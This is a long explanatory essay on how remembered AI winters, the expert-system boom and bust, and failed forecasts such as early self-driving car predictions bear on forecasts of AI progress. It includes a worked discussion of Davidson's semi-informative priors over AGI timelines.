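# How remembered AI winters and past technology failures shape forecasts of AI progress

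## What an AI winter is and what it would mean for one to skew a forecast

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) falls sharply and interest in it declines, after the field fails to meet high expectations. The usual chronology has two winters, one in the middle and late 1970s and a longer one from around 1987 through the 1990s. Researchers, funders and lawmakers still cite these winters, along with accidents and failed technologies from other fields, when they judge current AI systems. Some cite the winters as a reason to distrust bold forecasts, while others think the memory of them has made experts timid.

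Three episodes come up most often. In 1966 an official committee found that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not in prospect, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. The British government used a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill to justify ending AI support at all but two universities. Companies and governments took up expert systems from about 1980 and had largely given up on them by the early 1990s.

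Historians disagree about whether AI had a winter in the 1970s. Luke Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) compares several histories of the field. Some put the start of a winter near 1973, while one puts the start of a boom in 1975. The historian Thomas Haigh, who wrote *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, denies that there was a winter in the 1970s at all. But even he calls the slump that followed expert systems "the real AI winter", so that episode is the more useful one to study in detail.

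### The expert-system boom

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist by applying hand-written if-then rules. Its builders interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, tested the rules on sample cases, and went back with questions when the program got a case wrong. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford developed the approach on problems in chemistry and medicine, but the program that persuaded companies to buy expert systems did the more routine job of checking order forms.

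Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, let customers assemble a VAX computer from a list of about 400 components, and most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Orders came in with parts that were missing or would not work together. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which held up production. DEC had tried several times to automate the job and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to build a prototype, which he called R1 and DEC later renamed XCON.

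The program added whatever was missing from an order and drew diagrams showing where each part should go. A typical system had about 90 parts and took about a thousand steps to configure. At each step, the program compared the unfinished configuration with all its rules and applied one that fitted, preferring the most specific. Under one rule, roughly, the program checked the panel space if it was placing modules in slots, the next module was a terminal multiplexer with no panel space assigned, and enough slots of the right type were free.

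John McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, recalls that the April 1979 prototype had about 250 rules and that he guessed from its mistakes that it held half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, because the awkward cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the ordinary ones. DEC then gave the program 50 recent orders and had six experts check the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them involved finer detail than the human configurers worked at. DEC used the program regularly from January 1980.

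DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system, according to Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM, while Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, written at the height of the boom, puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year. Either sum was large enough to attract imitators. For several years, the same article notes, XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which other firms could judge the technology, so a great deal of enthusiasm rested on one program. When the Time article was written, Du Pont had 200 systems running and expected 2,000 by 1990, while IBM had 50 and expected the number to double every year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to textbook figures that Muehlhauser quotes.

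Governments also added money, in response to Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for a response on the scale of the space shuttle, warning that Japan would otherwise overtake American computing as it had overtaken American makers of televisions and motorcycles. His warning was a historical analogy, an argument that a present case will go like a named past one, and the remembered failure pushed spending up. American companies formed a research consortium with government backing. Britain launched the Alvey programme, which restored funding that the field had lost because of the Lighthill report, and Europe launched ESPRIT.

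The largest American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost at about $600 million over five years, rising from $50 million in the first year to $150 million in the third, with later budgets depending on progress. One of the plan's examples was a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. Aircraft flew towards it in groups of four and then split in four directions, and the radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost them all. Programmers at home needed several days to send out a fix. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such tactics immediately, and it chose three applications to drive the work: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for combat pilots, and a system to help manage battles for an aircraft-carrier group.

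DARPA promised Congress direct military uses. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, the programme assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and lacked only faster hardware. If the methods themselves were the obstacle, faster hardware would not make any of the three applications work.

### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" entered print through a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, and a different McDermott, the builder of XCON, also sat on it.

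Drew McDermott described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He sketched a worst case for five years ahead. In it, Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll". The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere and the Japanese government leaves computing. Every start-up fails, the large companies lose interest, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. He told the audience that he did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely, though later retellings tend to present him as having predicted it.

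His colleagues disagreed about whether and how disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank of Yale thought the press was irrelevant and worried about big companies, which he saw setting up AI groups with people who had barely worked in AI. He feared that the groups would produce less than promised and that the companies' presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott doubted that disappointment would start such a chain of events. He argued that customers who had expected too much would become better informed and would carry on as long as a fair share of the systems proved useful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University forecast "an AI dusk". Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among the companies but expected government funding to hold and probably to grow.

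An audience member then asked for examples of working expert systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named several, but said he did not know how owners outside DEC were using their systems or what the systems saved.

Participants also discussed which earlier technologies to compare AI with. Chandrasekaran rejected the comparison with machine translation, which he thought had rested on too few ideas. He preferred biotechnology, where companies had made incredible claims and then gone back to solid research. A member of the audience suggested dirigibles, which were a dead end, and television, which took decades to get from the laboratory to the market. Each comparison leads to a different forecast. Forecasters call the set of past cases they treat as similar a reference class, and nobody in the discussion offered a rule for choosing one.

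### The bust

XCON continued to work, but maintaining it became too much work, and most other companies were never able to adopt a system like it.

In 1981 John McDermott called adding knowledge to the program straightforward, since each rule states the situation in which it applies, but DEC found it harder. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at the company, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the engineers who took over the program were not AI experts, that none of them knew the language it was written in, and that they needed about a year and much help from the university. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. DEC kept adding options to its machines, so the rules had to keep changing. There were 2,500 rules when Polit wrote. After seven years there were about 6,200, roughly half of which changed every year, and DEC was writing a new rule language to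 make the changes manageable. It trained people for this kind of work through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. DEC could afford them, and it had worked closely with university AI laboratories since the 1970s. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that few other firms had these advantages, and a shortage of specialists had driven up wages. Companies had bought the software to save on scarce experts, but they needed to hire these specialists to run it.

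Hype alone does not explain the outcome. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold and disputed idea, earned their inventors Turing Awards (computing's highest honour), and reached the market through start-ups close to universities. The database companies, including Oracle, thrived. A forecaster in 1984 judging only by the level of excitement would have had trouble telling the two technologies apart.

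In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run the main AI programming language, collapsed as ordinary workstations caught up. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle. The agency's leaders then let its Strategic Computing program fade away and turned to high-performance numerical computing. They did this partly out of disappointment and partly because of the general budget cuts of the Reagan years, so the episode was not purely a reaction to failed hype.

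Haigh writes that by the end of the decade events were unfolding just as Drew McDermott had described them, but the events match his description less closely when compared item by item.

| Worst case sketched in 1984 | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic Computing collapses as its vehicles fail to roll | Largely came true by the end of 1987, though the speech-recognition work went well |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan leaves computing | Not within five years: the ten-year project was still running in 1989 and gave up its original goals in the 1990s |
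| Every start-up fails | Partly: the Lisp-machine market went in 1987, and most Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s |
| The large companies lose interest | Partly, and late: Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the field by the early 1990s |
| No money for anything connected with AI | Did not happen: DARPA still paid for some AI work, and South Korean funding for AI rose |
| Researchers rename their projects | Came true, and had begun before the bust |

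On the last point, a businessman at the panel said that his company was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI" altogether. In the following years, researchers on neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems, used labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition for their work. The first row also needs qualifying, because the money moved and thinned out over several years rather than stopping on a single date. According to the publisher's summary of *Strategic computing*, the standard history of the programme, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research aimed at AI between 1983 and 1993.

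Even so, the slump was long. By 2010, English-language texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak, and nobody won a Turing Award for AI between 1995 and 2010. A market, a set of government programmes and AI's reputation collapsed, but teaching held up better. In 1991, the model curriculum of the two main computing societies made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student.

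### What it takes to show that memory skews forecasts

The claim that AI winters distort forecasts of AI has three parts: people recall the winters when they forecast, their forecasts err in a consistent direction, and the recall causes the error. One of these can be true without the others.

The first is the easiest to support. In a 1982 *Fortune* interview quoted by Muehlhauser, Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said that his field was "being whipsawed by our history" and that unmet expectations could bring great disappointment "as happened before". Participants in the 1984 panel recalled the past throughout their discussion.

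However, it matters whose memory it is. Personal memory is what someone recalls of an episode they lived through. Collective memory is the version a community passes on through textbooks, talks and websites, including to people who were not there. Both were present on the panel. A questioner raised DARPA's speech-understanding programme of the early 1970s, which had ended in severe cuts, and asked what would be different this time. Ohlander answered that he had not been there and was relying on what others had told him. On that basis he put the chance of a repeat at "nil", about three years before DARPA gave up its vehicle.

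People with a stake in an episode can also shape how it is collectively remembered. Roland and Shiman (2002) began *Strategic Computing*, their history of the DARPA programme of that name, under a contract with the agency. The official in charge wanted them to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues and to tell the story from the interviewees' point of view. His successor cancelled the contract, reasoning that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals and achievements, but Roland came to believe that they wanted a single account they could all support.

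If personal memory skews forecasts, researchers who were active in 1987 should forecast differently from younger ones. But if collective memory skews them, a comparison by age may show no difference, because both groups have absorbed the same story. Someone who finished a doctorate in 1985 is now close to seventy, so most people forecasting AI today can have only a collective memory of that period.

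The second claim depends on the difference between an error, which is a single miss, and a bias, which is a tendency to miss in the same direction. Suppose ten people each forecast the year in which AI will pass some milestone. If five answers are four years too late and five are four years too early, everyone has made an error, but the errors average zero and the group has no bias. If all ten are four years too late, the average error is four years. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because all ten were forecasting the same event and one surprise could have caused every miss. Stronger evidence would be errors in the same direction across many separate milestones. We can't yet measure the error in survey forecasts of human-level AI, because the event hasn't happened.

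The third claim, about cause, is the hardest to establish, as Schank's remarks at the panel show. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. By 1984 he had not done it, and he told the audience that he might not manage it in fifty. He also said that he kept discovering why the problems were hard, so his caution may have come from remembering the failed forecast, from the research or from both. Even if the memory did make him more cautious, that would not show that it skewed his forecast. A memory skews a forecast only if it makes the forecast less accurate, and Schank's first forecast had been too early, so he may have learned from it.

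Forecasts of AI could also come out too late for reasons unrelated to winters. In 1963, before any of the episodes in this history, the mathematician Claude Shannon observed, in a passage Muehlhauser reprints, that people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are mostly "far too conservative". If Shannon was right, forecasts of AI would tend to come out too late even if the field had no failures to remember. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare forecasters who differ in little except what they remember, or remind only some forecasters of the winters and compare their forecasts with the rest.

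People who remember the bust that followed the AI excitement of the early 1980s as the failure of a promise of human-level AI may also be remembering a promise that few people made. Muehlhauser concludes, on what he calls mixed evidence, that the excitement was about narrow commercial products and hardly at all about machines with general human abilities. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three published predictions of anything like human-level AI between 1971 and 1992.

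Writers who invoke the winters take roughly three positions. Some argue that the field's record of broken promises is good evidence about new ones, so forecasts should be more cautious. Others argue that experts became cautious after the failures and stayed cautious after the reasons had gone, so they now expect progress later than it arrives. A third group argues that the familiar story of the winters is wrong in important respects, so any argument based on it, for or against caution, starts from a faulty premise.

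## The view that past failures should hold forecasts down

The simplest argument for holding forecasts down, as Muehlhauser describes it, is that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Its best-known defenders say the mistake recurs because researchers write a program that does something impressive, take it for the first step towards general intelligence, and judge the remaining distance by how easy that step was.

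### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI from 1965 until at least 2012, called the field's characteristic mistake the "first-step fallacy", building on a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. People who commit the fallacy picture a continuum with AI at the far end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, although a monkey that gets closer to the moon by climbing can never reach it that way.

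According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion forty years after the prediction, and it could only play chess. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, found it growing explosively. He recalled that a few years later the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", because their methods did not work on larger problems.

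Dreyfus did not persuade the researchers he criticized. Papert (1968) replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, where he ridiculed an argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Muehlhauser (2016) rated Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years. He guessed that he would have found it persuasive at the time, but said he could not be confident of that.

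The fallacy shows that early success does not guarantee later success, but early success can still be evidence, because a field on the right path has early successes too. A critic who told the monkey story about the first rockets would have been wrong. To use the fallacy against a particular technology, a forecaster needs a separate reason to think that progress will stop short of the goal. Dreyfus's reason was his belief that programs lacked common sense, which he saw as the obstacle researchers kept running into.

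### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, remembers the second AI winter. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Her paper describes a cycle in which an apparent breakthrough leads researchers to predict that "true AI" will arrive soon, funding follows, and a winter sets in when progress stalls. She illustrates the cycle with Drew McDermott's 1984 scenario.

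Mitchell argues that the overconfidence comes from four mistaken assumptions about intelligence. One is the assumption Dreyfus described, that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. She sees it in IBM's description of its Watson system as a first step into a new era of computing, and in press coverage that described the language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence.

People also wrongly assume that whatever they find easy will be easy for a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily but struggle to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People overlook how hard seeing and moving are because evolution has made them effortless. Mitchell thinks the AI researcher Andrew Ng made this mistake in 2016, when he said that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that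 takes a typical person less than a second. Someone who reasons this way will expect a machine that beats champions at Go to navigate a crowded street soon afterwards.

Names can also make programs seem more capable than they are. In 1976 McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming parts of a program after the abilities programmers hoped they would have. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested that he call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell makes the same criticism of the names of tests that researchers use to compare systems. A program can beat the human score on a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, and newspapers then report that computers read better than people.

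The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer with enough processing power and the right software wouldn't need a body. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human concepts depend on the body and that human reasoning depends on emotion. This is the weakest of the four reasons for long forecasts. Even if human intelligence needs a body, a machine might get the same results in another way, and systems trained largely on text have made much progress without one.

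Mitchell wrote in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and her account of what AI could not do describes the systems of that year. She also thought the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue. No new winter had arrived by late 2026, but five years is too short to prove her wrong.

### The driverless cars promised for 2020

Mitchell's main example of overconfidence is the self-driving car. In 2015 The Guardian predicted in a headline that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. In 2016 Business Insider forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Teslas with full self-driving within a year. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that none of these predictions had come true.

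Since then, driverless taxis have become an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and now operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its paid rides have grown from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 now, as Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports. Tesla removed the safety operators from its taxis in Austin in January 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*.

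Driverless fleets are still tiny compared with the forecasts. Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each city, reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas in mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers.

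Waymo also suspended operations in San Antonio for five months after its cars got stuck on flooded roads, UA.News reports. In November 2026 it took its cars off all American freeways after several traffic incidents, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

Forecasts made from 2015 to 2019 were badly wrong about when self-driving cars would arrive and how widely they would be used. People who concluded from the missed deadline that the technology would not progress were also wrong. Waymo's weekly rides have grown tenfold since May 2024, so the slow pace of the early years was a poor guide to what followed. The case is a reason to add years to a bold forecast, but not to predict that the technology will never arrive.

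### What current sceptics take from history

The psychologist Gary Marcus draws on the same example to dispute the forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can, is two or three years away. In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he reprints a passage he drafted in the summer of 2025, in which he claimed that such timelines do not "even pass the sniff test". He listed things that language models got wrong, including telling the time, counting letters and keeping to the rules of chess. He thought that nobody had a principled solution to any of these problems and found it incredible that all would be solved within 24 to 36 months.

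His lesson from the past is about the "last mile", the gap between a system that usually works and one that people can rely on. He wrote that Waymo's cars could drive around Menlo Park, California, a decade earlier but had still not faced a winter in Buffalo. The flooded roads of San Antonio are another example of this gap. Waymo has begun to close it, however, and in September 2026 opened in Denver, which gets plenty of snow.

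Marcus's list of errors describes the models of mid-2025, and parts of it no longer apply to later ones. His point about reliability has held up better. He forecasts AGI sooner than his tone suggests, writing that even if society has 10 to 20 years to prepare, "it's not a lot". He also worries that if people hear too many false alarms, they may ignore the warning when AGI really is close.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) draw their historical comparisons from electricity and the internet rather than from AI's own booms. They count both as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still transform society. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and advise on how to treat it. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

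Their argument depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In his slides, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of invention, a code editor built on them as innovation, and people making simple apps with AI as an early form of diffusion. He sees a big gap between models and useful products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields, adoption lags decades behind technical capability because institutions and regulators limit its speed. According to a course page at Aalborg University, their view is that the effects of AI will unfold gradually over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control.

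*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI belongs with earlier technologies. The objection is fair. Slow adoption is good evidence about when AI will change hospitals or courts, but much weaker evidence about when a laboratory will build a system with general human abilities, which is the subject of many AI forecasts.

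### How much seventy years of failure should count

Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor all rely on the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out rather than from the details of the present one. The method can be made precise enough to show how far a record of failure should lower a forecast. Davidson did this for AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost.

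He started from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about the sunrise. If you know only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, the rule puts the chance that it rises tomorrow at (N+1)/(N+2), as if you had also seen one earlier day with a sunrise and one without. If every year since the field's founding conference in 1956 counts as a failed attempt at AGI, the rule gives a 20% chance of success between 2020 and 2036.

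Davidson thought this figure too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, so he let the forecaster choose a lower starting probability.

Call the chance of success in the first year 1/m. This is like having already seen m imaginary years, one of them a success. Each real year of failure adds one to the total, so after n failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(m+n). The chance of failure in that year is (m+n−1)/(m+n), in the year after it is (m+n)/(m+n+1), and so on. When we multiply N of these fractions together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success in the next N years is then

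N/(m+n+N−1).

A forecaster who picks m as the starting point expects an even chance of success within the first m−1 years. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, so m=20 can reasonably represent an optimist of that time. Davidson's central choice, m=300, can represent a sceptic. The years from 1956 to 2026 count as 70 failures.

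| Chance of success in the first year | Ten-year forecast made in 1956 | Ten-year forecast after 70 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 91% | 12% |
| 1/20 (optimist) | 34% | 10% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 (sceptic) | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The optimist has to give up more than two thirds of the original forecast. In 1956 the optimist expected an even chance of AGI by 1975. After 70 years without success, the even-odds date is 2115, because each failed year pushes it back by two years. Past failure therefore refutes the optimists of the 1960s. The sceptic's forecast hardly changes, since someone who expected the work to take centuries has no reason to be surprised by seven decades of failure. If a forecaster puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 3%, that figure is low almost entirely because of what the forecaster believed at the start.

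Davidson reached the same conclusion, that the failure to develop AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is unlikely by 2036. But that failure does rule out high forecasts based only on initial optimism. Under this formula, 70 failures keep every ten-year forecast below 12.5%, however optimistic the forecaster was in 1956.

The record matters more to people who are unsure whether the optimist or the sceptic is right. Seventy failures in a row had a 21% chance on the optimist's assumptions and an 81% chance on the sceptic's. Someone who started by giving the two equal weight should now favour the sceptic by nearly four to one, and their ten-year forecast falls from 19% to about 4%. So the history of failure can lower a forecast a great deal, but mainly by showing which starting assumptions were more reasonable.

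The failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence for the stronger claim that AGI is impossible. Davidson calculated that someone who gave that claim a 20% chance in 1956, and otherwise started from m=300, would have raised it only to 23% by 2020. Someone who otherwise started from m=10 would have raised it to 67%, because they would have expected AGI long before then.

### What counts as an attempt

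Calendar years are a crude way to count attempts. Researchers in 1960 had a tiny fraction of today's computing power. If AGI needs a lot of computing power, their failures are weak evidence of what can be done now, and most of the serious attempts have been recent.

When Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, it rose to 15%. Some of the rise to 15% came from his also giving half the weight to a later starting date for the count.

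The starting date affects an optimist's forecast much more than a sceptic's. Davidson estimates that computing power comparable with a human brain's first became affordable around 2000, at about $1 billion. If the count begins then, it includes only 26 years without AGI. Under the formula, the optimist's chance of AGI in the next ten years then rises from 10% to 18%, and the sceptic's from 2.6% to 3.0%.

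One can also argue for an earlier start, because people have tried to automate their work since antiquity. Davidson gave the ancient years less weight because technology progressed slowly then, and found that the period from 5000 BC to 1956 was equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years of attempts. Adding those years brings the chance of AGI by 2036 to between 1% and 7%.

The winters also complicate the count, because Davidson counts only years of sustained research. A year in which nobody worked on AI would not count as an attempt, and each winter year, with little money and few researchers, should count as less than a full year. In this calculation, the winters are therefore the weakest evidence of failure, although people often cite them as the clearest proof that AI fails.

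A forecaster could also count AI booms. Two have ended without AGI, so Laplace's original rule would give the third a one-in-four chance of producing it. That figure is high mostly because two cases provide little evidence.

### Which past cases to compare

All of these results depend on m, and the choice of m depends on what AGI resembles. Any case belongs to many classes with different track records, and the outside view provides no rule for choosing among them. This is known as the reference class problem. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a plain-language guide to the model, describes the choice of classes and the adjustments for different ways of counting attempts as the most important part of the framework.

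Davidson used four:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so he adjusted for that and got first-year chances from 1 in 50 (optimistic) to 1 in 300 (conservative), with 1 in 3,000 as a floor. He considered this the most relevant class.
- **Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** He assumed that there were ten and that fewer than one in twenty would arrive within a decade, which suggests a first-year chance below 1 in 100.
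- **Past inventions that transformed work and society.** If there have been two, the chance should be below about 1 in 130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians had resolved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. The data here were the best of the four, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He called all these arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could choose figures three or more times higher or lower than his. If each calendar year counts as one attempt, moving from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3,000 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 0.5%.

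Some readers thought this was a fatal flaw. One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the forum version of the guide, objected that the "first trial" of a research programme is not a clear-cut event that can be given a sensible probability and called the method useless. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post announcing Davidson's work, pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality.

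Davidson had anticipated the second complaint. He included the class of technologies under development in 2020 to keep the method from predicting too many breakthroughs when applied to every ambitious project at once. The first complaint is harder to answer. His best answer is that forecasters can replace the starting chance with a judgement about a longer period, such as how likely a field like AI was to succeed in its first hundred years. This is easier to think about, but it still relies on judgement.

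The less formal versions of the argument have the same difficulty. Mitchell compares today's AI with earlier AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity, but someone else could compare it with powered flight or nuclear weapons. A writer who cites history as a reason for caution therefore needs to justify the choice of comparison.

### What present systems can show

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the number of researchers, the computing power they used, and whether AGI existed yet. He asked what that person should believe. The person would know nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson lists this as a weakness of his approach and says that for some people the missing evidence is the most important.

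In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower near-term forecasts, because the best systems were so far from AGI. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 dropped from 8% to 4.6%. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so a forecaster in late 2026 cannot simply repeat the adjustment. The systems' abilities may now be a reason to raise the estimate.

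Defenders of the historical view can reply that impressive abilities are what misled forecasters in the past, and that Dreyfus's fallacy is a warning against trusting them. But anyone who applied that warning as a blanket rule would ignore the evidence even in the year before AGI arrived. The warning is more useful when a critic names what is missing, as Marcus does, because researchers can then test whether the next system still lacks it.

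Under Bayes' rule, a forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster interprets today's systems. Suppose a forecaster decides that these systems are ten times as likely to exist if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. The sceptic's forecast would rise from 2.6% to about 21%, and the optimist's from 10% to about 53%. If the forecaster decides that the systems are equally likely in both cases, neither forecast changes. The record of past failures doesn't show whether the right factor is ten or one, and the choice between them changes the sceptic's forecast far more than seventy years of failure did.

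## The view that the winters made experts too cautious

Forecasters who mark down expert predictions of AI because earlier ones failed are counting those failures twice if the experts have already adjusted for them. People who think the winters made experts too cautious believe that the experts have adjusted, and by too much.

### Forecasts of human-level AI after 1973

The main evidence comes from Muehlhauser, who concluded in 2016 that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. He thought this was partly because many had learned from the failure of the early optimism. The collection of forecasts he examined includes three from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men based their dates on when computing power, if its trend continued, might match their estimates of the human brain's. Their dates had little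 to do with the excitement about expert systems.

Daniel Crevier described the same change of habit in his 1993 history of AI. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, he writes that researchers seemed to have learned to guard against the founders' exaggerations. Older researchers had realized during the 1970s that their schedule was "way ahead of reality". When AI revived in the 1980s, some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming, so the lesson could spread beyond those who had learned it firsthand.

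In 1977 John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, said that creating AI would take five to 500 years and need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". A range that wide was almost impossible to get wrong, but he may have been serious, because he thought AI required conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict.

In 1991 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more", a remark Haigh quotes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. Yet Brooks (2018) thinks the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into the field for its first sixty years. Both remarks can be true if researchers kept the goal but stopped talking about it.

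The count of three forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the collection's 65 forecasts, 46 come from the earliest AI scientists, from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or from people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the collectors had missed and suspected there were many more. The collection also has only five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists from before 1971, so the fall to three is small. Most early AI papers gave no date either, so leaving one out was normal before anyone had a failure to regret. But there were far more AI researchers by the 1980s, so one would have expected more forecasts.

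Researchers may also have kept saying things they no longer published. In McDermott and colleagues' transcript of the 1984 panel, Chandrasekaran recalled that even five years earlier, AI people went around saying they were going to clone the human mind. That would have been around 1979, well after the silence is supposed to have begun.

### Why a long forecast is the safe one

The proposed explanation is that researchers protect their reputations by predicting distant dates or, more safely still, by making no forecast. Suppose a researcher announces that human-level AI will arrive in 20 years. If it doesn't, critics can quote the failed forecast for decades, as they still quote Simon's 1957 forecast about chess. If the researcher instead says 100 years and AI arrives in 20, the error is much larger, but many colleagues will have made the same mistake and few people will look up the forecast.

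A failed forecast can also embarrass the forecaster's colleagues, which gives them a reason to discourage forecasts that might fail. In 2005 Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, announced a company that would use neuroscience to pursue human-level AI. A critique by the computer scientist Peter Kassan opens with that announcement, and Skeptic magazine introduced the critique by recalling that computer scientists and futurists had been promising human-level AI "soon" for decades. Hawkins's company was judged against forecasts that others had made. When five robots drove themselves across 132 miles of Nevada desert that year, the New York Times' *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005) still described AI as a field that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered".

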